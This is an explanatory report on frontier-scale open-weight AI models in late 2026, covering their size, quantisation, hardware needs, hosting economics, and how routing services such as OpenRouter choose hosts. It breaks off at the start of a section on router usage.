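# Open-weight models too large for a personal device, and the services that give access to them

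## What are open-weight models, and who stands between them and the user?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with a fairly short program they are enough to run it. A closed model's weights stay with its developer and the developer's chosen cloud partners. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models are closed; Moonshot AI's Kimi, DeepSeek's models and Amazon's Ergo are open-weight.

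The largest open-weight models are too large to run on any computer that a private person is likely to own. Most people who use one therefore do so over the internet, much as they would use a closed model, through a company that runs it for them. Often there are one or two other companies between that company and the user.

### Weights, tokens and what "open" covers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often only parts of words. To answer a question, a computer runs the question's tokens through a long series of calculations using fixed numbers called weights, which produces a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Engineers call this inference, while training is the earlier process that sets the weights. They also call the weights parameters and measure a model's size by how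 many it has, which is 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A copy of the weights works exactly as well as the original, and running it requires no contact with the developer. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can keep using the model, train it further (fine-tuning) or sell access to it, as far as the licence allows.

Publishing only the weights does not make a model open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a separate definition for AI in 2024. It requires a developer to publish the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included this information about the data. (The ten points that Mozilla prints as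 the OSI definition are from the older software definition, which does not cover training data.) Digital Trends says Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is not fully open source because Moonshot has withheld part of the training data and training process. Mozilla's technology chief gives an example of a complete release, in which a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code together. With only the weights, an outsider can run and modify a model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

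Sources define "open weight" differently. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, calls a model "fully open" if it has an OSI-approved licence such as MIT or Apache, and reserves "open weight" for models whose licences restrict use, such as Meta's Llama. By that definition, a model with secret training data can still be fully open. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls both kinds open weights and labels each model "unrestricted" or "restricted use". Epoch AI's broader definition is more useful for questions of access, since anyone can download the files in either case.

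### From the developer to the user

The developer's part can end with uploading the weights. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models, on 4 November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next day. A repository stores the files and gives out copies, but it doesn't have to run the model. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* holds the files, a licence and some short instructions. Once vLLM, a free program for serving models, is installed, a one-line command starts a server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

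Such a format is an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. Many companies have adopted OpenAI's API, so an app can often switch suppliers by changing little more than an address and a model name. The chain of companies described below depends a good deal on this compatibility.

A host is a company that downloads the weights, loads them onto its own or rented machines and sells access. Some developers look for hosts. When DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, it invited anyone with 2,000 GPUs (the processors that run most AI) and a storage cluster to contact it about large-scale deployment.

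Suppose a programmer pastes an error message into a coding assistant whose maker has chosen Kimi K3.1 Pro as the model. The request then travels as follows.

1. The app adds its own instructions and the earlier conversation, and sends the whole text to an API.
2. A router receives it, picks one of the hosts that offer the model, and forwards the request. OpenRouter is the best-known example; Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes it as a marketplace that routes developers' traffic to hundreds of models.
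3. The host runs the inference on its machines.
4. The answer goes back along the same path, token by token.

Some apps skip the router and deal with a host directly.

The programmer pays the app, typically by subscription. The app pays the router by the token, and the router usually keeps a fee and pays the host, which pays for chips and electricity. The sums per request are small. Moonshot itself charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so a request of 2,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs 0.9 cents.

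The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing when other companies sell access to it. Moonshot requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, but many licences have no such condition, and hosts compete with the developer on price. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reports that other companies have sold DeepSeek's models for less than DeepSeek did. A developer can still earn money by hosting its own model. Amazon is well placed to do this because it trained Ergo, designed some of the chips Ergo runs on, and sells access to it through its own cloud.

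Professional testers also use hosting companies. Epoch AI's results include entries for Kimi K2.5 as served by Fireworks and GLM-4.7 as served by Together. Some published scores for open-weight models therefore measure the model as served by a particular host.

### Four ways to reach a model

Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, is available by every route, so it makes a convenient example.

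A company with its own machines can download the weights and run them. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* puts the minimum at four Nvidia GB300 GPUs for the most compressed version and sixteen for the uncompressed one. Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger still, at about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. Because this user holds the weights, no supplier of the model can cut off access, though the developer could sue over a breach of the licence.

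The same files also run on rented machines, such as those in Amazon's SageMaker service. The user controls a copy of the weights on the cloud company's hardware. The company can close the account, but the user can then take the files to another cloud.

Most software developers will find it simpler to buy access by the token, either from a separate host or from the model's developer. On Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens (Shivam, 2026, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*). The host holds the weights and can cut the customer off by closing the account or withdrawing the model.

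Finally, there are apps whose makers have already done one of these things. Whoever runs the model for the app has the weights, not the user. The app, the router and the host can each end the service, and the user may not learn which of them did.

A host can stop offering a model that its customers depend on. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send all requests for its older V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash, at V4.1-Flash prices, until a new Pro model was ready. It justified this with tests in which the newer model did better and cost less. That may well be right, but a customer who had built a product around V4-Pro could no longer buy it from DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek had published the V4 weights, the customer could still run the model themselves, and another host might still offer it. Having other hosts also helps during outages, since a failure at one does not stop the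 others. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* mentions an outage in October that left DeepSeek's servers unreachable for about five hours.

Users can reach a closed model only through bought access or an app, and either way the developer or one of its partners runs the model. A government can also use this control to restrict access. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026, and demand for European models outside American export control rose.

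How a user reaches a model also determines who is responsible for safeguards against harmful use. The developer trains some of these into the model, so they come with the download. Others are separate filters that a host runs around the model. Mistral, the French developer, warned with its latest release that the protections on its own API do not carry over to people who host the model themselves, so they have to build their own.

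### The large open-weight models of December 2026

By early December at least four developers had recent models of more than 500 billion parameters on offer for download.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion | 4 November 2026 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1.1 trillion | 1 December 2026 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 1 trillion | by 1 November 2026 |
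| V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 552 billion | 10 September 2026, updated 17 October |

DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in a new family. Kimi, Ergo and V4.1-Flash are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights to process each token. Ergo, for example, uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights per token.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, both Chinese, also belong in this group. GLM-5.3 succeeded GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models. MiMo-V2.6-Pro is the only large open-weight model that costs less per task than DeepSeek's in tests by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. American models include Meta's Muse Spark Open and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The OpenAI model, from August 2025, is much smaller and now well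 behind. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia plans to expand its Nemotron family.

Developers' claims about which model leads deserve some caution. Amazon (2026) ranks Ergo first or second on seven coding benchmarks among the open-weight models it compared. On one benchmark, DeepSWE, it reports 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 74.2 for Ergo and 69.5 for GLM-5.3, but gives no score for DeepSeek's model. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces results for Kimi K3.1 Pro in which the October update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scores 77.0 on DeepSWE v1.1, ahead of Kimi's 75.5. Scores from different test runs are not strictly comparable, but Ergo's second place on DeepSWE looks doubtful.

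### How far they trail closed models

The newest estimate, from 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scores 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scores 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368.

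The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and the other 29 of the 93 days are the time since then. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) mixes up the two figures when it says Kimi reached the American level within 93 days. The gaps at release don't show a steady trend either. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. He adds that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

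Other general estimates are somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and of four months in May 2026. The May figure corresponds to 8 points on Epoch's index of capabilities, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months in September, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's figure covers one model, tested in April, while Epoch averages over the leading models, and the two use different measures.

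How open-weight models compare with closed ones depends largely on the kind of work. In Amazon's runs, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, it scores 35.7 against Astra's 67.9, and results reproduced by IT之家 show nearly the same gap. Amazon also tested the models on tasks from its own businesses, whose data it keeps out of training. Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and Astra 80.8, against 65.4 for Ergo and 58.6 for Kimi. Amazon had reason to want a smaller gap, which makes this result more believable than most company benchmarks. Epoch finds a gap of six to seven months in cyber skills. Three to four months is therefore a fair estimate for the general indices, but it probably understates the gap on science and unfamiliar tasks.

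Tom's Hardware points out that Mozilla's comparison is between hosted models accessed through APIs, and that the situation is quite different for people who want to run the model themselves. In Mozilla's September data, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below.

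## Why can the largest open models not run on a personal device?

A computer needs a model's weights in memory to run it, and has to read a good part of them for every token it produces. The largest open-weight models are too big for the memory of a phone or laptop. Even a machine with enough memory may read it too slowly to answer at a useful speed.

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released on 27 July 2026, is a good example because its dimensions are public and several companies have measured how fast it runs. The same calculations apply to its successor, K3.1 Pro, whose files are the same size according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from Spheron, which rents out GPUs.

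### The size of the files

Moonshot's model card, reproduced in Dell's *Kimi K3*, lists a total of 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common precision for weights, they would take 5.6 TB. Moonshot used quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. This saves memory and reading time but rounds the weights, since four bits can represent only 16 values. Moonshot applied the rounding during the later stages of training so that the model could adapt to it. The 4-bit files are therefore the original model rather than a reduced copy.

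At four bits each, 2.8 trillion weights come to 1.4 TB, which some accounts give as the size of K3 or K3.1 Pro. Spheron and Hyperstack, two GPU rental companies, both found that the actual download is 1,560.94 GB.

Part of the difference comes from scaling factors. Sixteen values cannot cover both very small and very large weights, so the format gives each group of 32 weights a shared 8-bit factor by which to multiply them. That adds a quarter of a bit per weight, making 4.25 bits. The rest comes from parts of the model that Moonshot did not compress to four bits. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page from a research firm that covers the chip industry, lists the attention layers and the output layer among them, and Unsloth's *Kimi K3* confirms that they use 16 bits. (Unsloth makes compressed copies of open-weight models.)

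The compressed part has 2.723 trillion weights, according to qtum's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a Hugging Face page by a user who also makes such copies. The dimensions on the model card give the same number. At 4.25 bits each, these weights take 1,447 GB. The remaining 114 GB is enough for 57 billion weights at 16 bits, bringing the total to 2.78 trillion, which rounds to Moonshot's 2.8 trillion.

A good phone has about 12 GB of memory and a well-equipped laptop 32 GB, so you would need 130 such phones or 49 such laptops to hold K3. Nvidia's B300, a current data-centre accelerator (a processor built for this kind of work, usually a GPU), has 288 GB, so six could hold the weights. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, offered K3 only through the cloud at release, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*.

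### Mixture-of-experts

K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token. Like the other very large models, it is a mixture-of-experts model. In 92 of its 93 layers, 896 blocks of weights called experts share much of the calculation. For each token, a small selector scores all of these experts and sends the token to the 16 with the highest scores. Two more experts process every token.

Each of the 896 experts has about 33 million weights per layer. Each token uses 16 experts in each of 92 layers, which adds up to 48.6 billion active weights. The other 55.4 billion active weights are in parts of the model that every token passes through, such as attention.

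This design saves a lot of calculation but no memory. The selection happens again in every layer and for every token, so the next token may need any of the 896 experts, and all of them have to be available. Some are rarely selected, though. When qtum counted the selections in one layer over a sample of text, the expert selected most often had 57,948 and the one selected least often had 52.

### How fast the memory can be read

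If all 104 billion active weights took 4.25 bits each, the machine would have to read about 55 GB for each token. A desktop computer that reads 500 GB a second, which is fast for a desktop, could produce at most nine tokens a second, even if the whole model fitted in its memory.

The real limit is lower because more than half of the active weights take 16 bits each. The chosen experts come to 26 GB and the rest to 111 GB, a total of 137 GB per token. At 500 GB a second, that allows fewer than four tokens a second. K3 also always writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the reasoning and answer total 2,000 tokens, the user waits about nine minutes.

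Programs can also leave weights on a disk and fetch them when needed, which requires less memory but is much slower. A fast solid-state drive reads perhaps 7 GB a second, so reading the 137 GB needed for each token takes about 20 seconds, and 2,000 tokens take nearly 11 hours. A machine with enough memory for the 111 GB that every token uses would only have to fetch experts from the disk, which cuts the wait to about two hours. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would reduce it further. Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes an older Kimi model with one trillion parameters slowing from between 5 and 10 tokens a second to less than one when part of a compressed copy is on disk.

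Data-centre accelerators have much faster memory than personal devices. A B300 reads about 8 TB a second, so eight together could in principle produce about 470 tokens a second for one user. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 111 tokens a second on eight GPUs of this generation. Passing results between the GPUs accounts for some of the lost time.

Speculative decoding can also produce several tokens from one reading of the weights. A much smaller model predicts the next few tokens, and K3 checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. vLLM's developers used this method to raise the speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on sixteen GPUs. It works best on predictable text. In their tests, K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass in coding and similar tasks, and 2.6 in creative writing.

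### The stored context

Besides the weights, the machine's memory has to hold the KV cache (for "keys and values"). In an ordinary attention layer, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and the cache stores intermediate results for each earlier token so that the machine doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with every token of the conversation, and each user needs a separate one.

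Moonshot designed K3 to keep its cache small. Only 24 of its 93 layers have a cache that grows with each token, while the other 69 store a summary of fixed size. Based on the dimensions that SemiAnalysis lists, the growing caches take about 28 KB per token at 16 bits. A coding session of 100,000 tokens needs 2.8 GB for them, and one that fills K3's limit of about a million tokens needs 29 GB. If all 93 layers had growing caches, the 100,000-token session would need nearly 11 GB.

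These amounts are small next to 1,561 GB of weights when the model serves a single user. They matter more to a host, because 64 such coding sessions at once need about 180 GB of cache, and some ways of dividing the model among GPUs store several copies of the same cache.

### Why a host pays less per token

A machine that serves one person reads 137 GB of weights to produce one token. If it serves 64 people at once, it can process a token for each of them in the same pass, which is called batching. It then reads the 111 GB of weights common to all tokens only once. The 64 tokens make 1,024 choices of expert in each layer, but many of these coincide. If the choices were random, they would fall on about 613 different experts per layer, or 990 GB of weights across all layers. The machine would then read about 1,100 GB for 64 tokens, which is 17 GB per token instead of 137. With 1,000 users at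 once, it would need practically every expert but would read only 1.6 GB per token.

Sharing a server among many users lowers the cost per token. The Turkish AI company OpenZeka measured 101 tokens a second for a single user on one server with eight B300 GPUs. With 64 users, each got 27 tokens a second, or 1,728 in total. Spheron listed such a server at $53.92 an hour on 12 November 2026. At that price and those speeds, a million tokens cost about $148 with one user and $8.67 with 64.

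- One user receives about 364,000 tokens in an hour, at a cost of $148 per million.
- Sixty-four users receive about 6.2 million tokens in an hour, at a cost of $8.70 per million.

The shared machine is 17 times cheaper per token, though each user waits almost four times as long for an answer. The saving is larger than the reduction in reading alone would explain, probably because the users also share the delays in coordinating eight GPUs. Both figures assume the server is always busy. Someone who rents it around the clock but uses it three hours a day pays nearly $1,200 per million tokens. Moonshot itself charged $15 per million output tokens for K3 at launch.

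To match that price on output alone, a person renting the server would have to generate about 1,000 tokens a second continuously, ten times what one user gets. Counting charges for input tokens would lower this threshold somewhat, but few individuals or small firms have nearly enough work to reach it. A year's rent at the November rate is about $470,000, and this was a "spot" price, which means the rental company can take the machine back without notice.

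Costs vary a good deal between set-ups. Spheron ran K3.1 Pro on one B300 server with 64 requests at once and got 2,073 tokens a second, at $6.65 per million output tokens. Lambda, which also rents out GPUs, got only 298 tokens a second from sixteen B200s, an earlier GPU with 192 GB of memory, while serving 32 requests with long inputs. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives a cost of $0.10 per million tokens, but that figure is not comparable with prices for output tokens because it appears to include input tokens, which are much cheaper to process and very numerous in the coding work it tested.

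Batching and speculative decoding don't combine well, since both use the computing power that sits idle while a GPU waits for memory. In OpenZeka's tests, speculative decoding raised a single user's speed from 101 to 188 tokens a second, but with 64 users it lowered each user's speed from 27 to 11.

### The smallest machines that work

Moonshot recommends running K3 on "supernodes" of 64 or more accelerators with fast connections between them, according to SemiAnalysis. This recommendation is for serving many people efficiently, since more accelerators let a host form larger batches and store more context. vLLM's developers put the minimum much lower, at eight B300s, eight of AMD's MI355X or sixteen B200s.

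| Accelerators | Total memory | Measured speed for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | 101 tokens a second for one user (OpenZeka) |
| 8 B200 | 1,536 GB | does not fit |
| 16 B200 | 3,072 GB | 9.3 tokens a second with 32 users (Lambda) |
| 32 H100 | 2,560 GB | 5.8 tokens a second for one user (Spheron) |

Eight B200s have 25 GB less memory than the files take up. They would have been enough if the estimate of 1.4 TB for the weights were correct, and Spheron warns that people who trust that estimate will run out of memory when loading is almost complete.

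The H100 is an older Nvidia accelerator with 80 GB of memory. Thirty-two of them have 2,560 GB in total, but each has to hold its own copy of much of the model outside the experts, which raises the memory needed from 1,561 GB to about 1,900 GB. The H100 also cannot calculate directly with 4-bit weights and has to convert them to 16 bits first. Spheron charged $70.40 an hour for 32 of them, more than for the B300 server, which is many times faster.

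*Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that hosts the model, gives the same minimum Nvidia set-ups but adds that the smallest useful ones for a commercial service are larger.

### What does run outside a data centre

Owners of powerful desktop computers can run K3 if they accept lower quality. Unsloth has published copies that store the experts at roughly one or two bits per weight, and has measured how far the copies' predictions differ from the original's.

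| Copy | Size | Memory needed | Same first choice of token as the original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original precision | 1,560 GB | 1.6 TB | – | 1.46 |
| Largest 2-bit | 861 GB | 880 GB | 90.4% | 1.74 |
| Smallest 2-bit | 711 GB | 726 GB | 84.1% | 2.13 |
| Smallest 1-bit | 594 GB | 610 GB | 78.9% | 2.58 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and 1 would be perfect. In the smallest copy, about one token in five would differ from the original's first choice. Many of these differences are harmless, since a sentence can usually continue in several good ways, but a wrong token in a program or a calculation can spoil everything after it. Unsloth calls the smallest copy "surprisingly usable", but these measurements don't show whether it is, because they cover single tokens and not finished work. Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6* compares finished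 work on one prompt, for an animation of an aquarium that cracks and bursts. The 1-bit copy ran at 36 tokens a second in that test, but on four B200 data-centre GPUs.

The compression method matters as much as the compressed size. Unsloth tested another group's 619 GB copy, which is slightly larger than Unsloth's own smallest copy, and measured a perplexity of 54.6. When qtum tried a cruder 1-bit format that keeps little more than the sign of each weight, perplexity rose to about 500,000 and the model was useless.

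qtum also removed the 64 least important experts in each layer and got the model down to 540 GB. That just fits in a computer with 512 GB of memory, because memory makers count in slightly larger units, but qtum's estimate of the memory needed to run it is a little over 512 GB. The removal raised perplexity only from 1.92 to 1.96, which was within the margin of error. The test used only about 6,000 tokens of text, however, so it could have missed a real loss, particularly on subjects for which the removed experts were useful.

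Compressing the experts helps less with speed than with memory. The parts that every token uses still have about eight bits per weight in Unsloth's smallest copy, so the computer must read about 68 GB for each token. The desktop that reads 500 GB a second could produce at most seven tokens a second. qtum ran Unsloth's copy on a server with eight H100s and 2 TB of ordinary memory, keeping the experts in the ordinary memory, and measured 11.5 tokens a second. qtum's own 1-bit copy with all its experts was smaller but produced only 6.8 tokens a second, because its weights take longer to unpack.

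Unsloth says the smallest copy can run on Nvidia's DGX Station, a very expensive desktop machine, or on a Mac Studio linked to a second device with 128 GB of memory. It gives no measured speed for either. Linking desktops combines their memory, but not their speed if each token has to pass through one machine after the other. Such a set-up can make sense for someone whose documents must not leave the building and who can wait for answers.

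Smaller models are more practical for most people, but they have to be much smaller. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* says even a 2-bit copy of that one-trillion-parameter model needs 350 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. A model with 30 billion parameters takes only 16 GB at 4.25 bits and fits on a laptop with 32 GB. If it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion parameters per token, a laptop that reads 100 GB a second from memory could produce up to about 60 tokens a second, faster than most people read. However, Mozilla's figures for single-GPU models show that such a model is much less capable than the leading ones.

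## How do routing services pass a request to a hosted model, and how widely are they used?

Hosts of the same open-weight model differ in price and speed, and any of them can fail. An app maker could open an account with each host and write a program that switches between them. A router does this for many customers. Marks (2026), in a profile of OpenRouter for the research firm Contrary, contrasts its single interface with the separate API connections that engineers would otherwise maintain.

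OpenRouter started in 2023 and calls itself the largest routing service. It offers more than 400 models from over 80 hosts. The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter* compares it to a retail store with a single bill, and says it became popular with developers mainly as a way to use open-weight models, many of them cheap and Chinese. An OpenRouter account also gives access to closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

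### One request, step by step

Suppose the coding assistant from the earlier example sends its requests for Kimi K3.1 Pro through OpenRouter. The steps below follow OpenRouter's documentation, *Models & Routing*, as of May 2026.

1. The app sends the text, the name of the model and a key that identifies the app maker's account.
2. OpenRouter rules out hosts that cannot do the job. If the request lets the model use tools, such as a program that searches the user's files, only hosts that support tools remain. The same goes for hosts that cannot produce an answer of the length requested.
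3. It removes any hosts that the app maker has excluded, for instance because they charge too much, compress the model too heavily or may store prompts.
4. It picks one of the remaining hosts, by default mainly on price.
5. It forwards the request, and the host runs the model and sends back the answer.
6. If the host returns an error, OpenRouter tries another one.
7. It deducts the cost from credit that the app maker has paid for in advance.

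Most of the exclusions in step 3 are optional. Unless the app maker turns them on, the list still includes hosts that may store data and hosts that support only some of the settings in the request.

An app maker can also list several models in order of preference. If every host of the first model fails, OpenRouter tries the second, and it charges for whichever model answers. By default, any error can trigger the switch, including downtime, a text too long for the first model, or a rejection by a moderation filter. The example in the documentation lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and MythoMax, an old open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, second. With that list, if a filter rejects a request to Claude, the request goes to a much weaker model. The reply includes the name of the model that answered, but the app doesn't have to show it to the user.

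### The price rule

When several hosts offer the same model, OpenRouter by default favours those that have had no significant outage in the last 30 seconds. From the cheapest of these, it picks one at random, with each host's chance proportional to the inverse square of its price. It keeps the other hosts as fallbacks.

A host with price *p* has a weight of 1/*p*², and its chance of getting the request is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For example, three hosts might charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, with all of them running well and included in the random draw.

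| Host | Price per million tokens | Weight | Chance of getting the request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 1 | 73% |
| B | $2 | 1/4 | 18% |
| C | $3 | 1/9 | 8% |

The average price is about $1.35. Sending every request to host A would be cheaper, but spreading the requests keeps one host from taking the whole load. OpenRouter gives uptime as the reason for the draw.

In the documentation's slightly different example, host B has just had a few outages. OpenRouter therefore leaves B out of the random draw for the first host, so A has a 90% chance of being chosen and C has a 10% chance. If A fails, OpenRouter tries C and then B, even though B is cheaper than C.

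Because the formula squares the price, hosts with many competitors have a strong reason to cut their prices. If ten hosts all charge $2, each gets a tenth of the requests. A host that halves its price to $1 gets 31%, so its income from the router rises by about half, though it has to process three times as many tokens. With only three hosts, the same cut would double the host's share but leave its income unchanged. A host can afford a lower price by compressing the model further, so the cheapest copy of a model may not be as good as the others.

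Speed does not affect the default draw, but customers can choose to sort hosts by throughput (tokens per second), latency (the delay before a response) or price. Adding ":nitro" to a model's name sorts by throughput. Sorting turns off the draw, and OpenRouter then tries the hosts in order. Customers who sort by price therefore always get the cheapest working host, which the default draw picks most of the time.

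Customers can also set a minimum speed. OpenRouter measures each host's speed over the last five minutes, so a customer can ask for hosts that delivered, for example, at least 50 tokens a second in 90% of recent requests. Slower hosts go to the end of the list but stay on it, so that a speed requirement never stops a request from running. If a customer sets a price cap, however, the request fails when no host charges less than the cap.

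### Pinning a host, and using one's own key

Some customers want the same host every time, perhaps because they have tested the model there or checked how that host handles data. By default, OpenRouter falls back on other hosts when a customer's preferred ones fail. To prevent this, the customer has to turn fallbacks off or set a list of the only hosts allowed. A request limited to one host fails whenever that host is down, so the customer loses much of the benefit of using a router.

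An app's user can pin a host only if both the app and the router allow it. Hermes Agent, an app from the AI company Nous Research, lets users set OpenRouter's options in a configuration file. Nous Research also runs its own gateway, Nous Portal, which picks the host centrally for each model. According to Nous Research's *provider routing*, Portal accepts no preferences from callers, and Hermes Agent ignores the user's settings when it sends requests there.

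A customer who already has an account with a host or a developer can give the router the key to that account. The router then sends requests under that key, and the host bills the customer directly. This suits companies that have negotiated a discount or have cloud credit to use up, and they still get the router's single format and automatic switching.

OpenRouter earns its money mainly from a fee on credit purchases (5.5% in 2025). At that rate, the 0.9-cent request to Kimi described earlier would cost about 0.05 cents more through OpenRouter than at Moonshot's own price. A company that spends $1 million a year on tokens would pay $55,000 in fees, so it may be worth dealing with hosts directly.

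### Hugging Face's move to OpenRouter

The repository Hugging Face also sells access to hosted models through a service called Inference Providers. It ran its own router for this until 16 November 2026, when it moved all requests for language models to OpenRouter. Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026) announced the move in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*.

Customers don't have to change their code. They keep their Hugging Face key, can still choose a host by adding its name after the model's, and can switch off hosts they don't want. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation* from August describes a router that picked the fastest available host by default. OpenRouter also considers price, so customers who never changed their settings may now get a cheaper and slower host than before.

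OpenRouter's measurements suggest that speed has improved overall. らぼまる's *Hugging Face、OpenRouterと連携 オープンウェイト運用強化* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, quotes the figures from the announcement:

- 46% fewer capacity errors
- a 16.9% improvement in the time to the first token
- 16.3% higher throughput

If 20 requests in 1,000 had failed for lack of capacity before, about 11 would fail now. These numbers come from OpenRouter. Hugging Face repeats them, but nobody independent appears to have checked them. It is also unclear from the quoted sentence whether the old routing was Hugging Face's or an earlier version of OpenRouter's. らぼまる cautions that not every set-up will get the same gains.

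The announcement lists live price, speed and reliability as the criteria for choosing a host, while the default rule in the May documentation uses only price and recent outages. OpenRouter may have changed the rule since May, or the announcement may be loosely worded. An undated guide on OpenRouter's website still lists inverse-square weighting by price as the method for spreading requests among hosts.

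### Routers that choose the model

Some routers choose the model for the customer, as well as who runs it. OpenRouter does this if the app writes "openrouter/auto" in place of a model's name.

Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, added a similar function to its AI gateway in October. A classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on earlier context, and the gateway uses the scores to pick a model. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the system's success rate was ten percentage points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026). Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how serious a failure would be. InfoQ adds that practitioners have questioned how the system keeps track of the stakes over a long session with an AI agent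 (a program that lets a model carry out a task in many steps). For example, a harmless-looking request late in a session might delete a customer's files.

Amazon announced a comparable feature for Bedrock in December. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) reports that inference costs in Amazon's early tests were 40 to 50% lower than when using the most capable model in a family for everything. Customers who already give simple tasks to a small model would save less.

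### Cloud catalogues

Bedrock, unlike OpenRouter, is a catalogue of models that Amazon runs in its own cloud, so the customer has one contract, with the company that operates the machines. A router may instead send the customer's text to a host they have never heard of. Microsoft and Google sell their own models alongside those of other developers in catalogues similar to Bedrock. Large companies often prefer these catalogues because they already keep their data with the cloud company and have agreed terms with it.

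But a catalogue offers less choice. Its owner decides which models to list, and the customer can't move a request to a cheaper host within the catalogue.

Routing services and model catalogues increasingly overlap. A catalogue can be one of the hosts to which a router sends requests. OpenRouter's home page, for example, shows that it can obtain Claude Opus 5, a closed model, from Anthropic, Google or Amazon Bedrock. Amazon has also put a gateway in front of Bedrock. It lets administrators decide which models each group of employees may use, set a spending limit in dollars and block further use when the group reaches it. Companies have reason to want such limits. Uber spent its entire AI budget for the year in four months, according to ITPro.

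### Assistants that work partly on the device

Phone and laptop assistants can divide the work between the device and a server. When Apple introduced Apple Intelligence in 2024, a model with about 3 billion parameters ran on the device, and requests too hard for it went to a larger model on Apple's servers. A 3-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 GB when compressed, which fits easily on a phone.

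This works much like a router that chooses the model, except that one of the models is on the phone. The small model answers quickly, works without a connection and costs the company nothing to run. The company that makes the device also decides what runs on the server, so the user doesn't choose a model or host, and hosts don't compete to serve the request. Someone who wants a particular frontier-scale open-weight model has to get it another way.

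### How much text goes through routers

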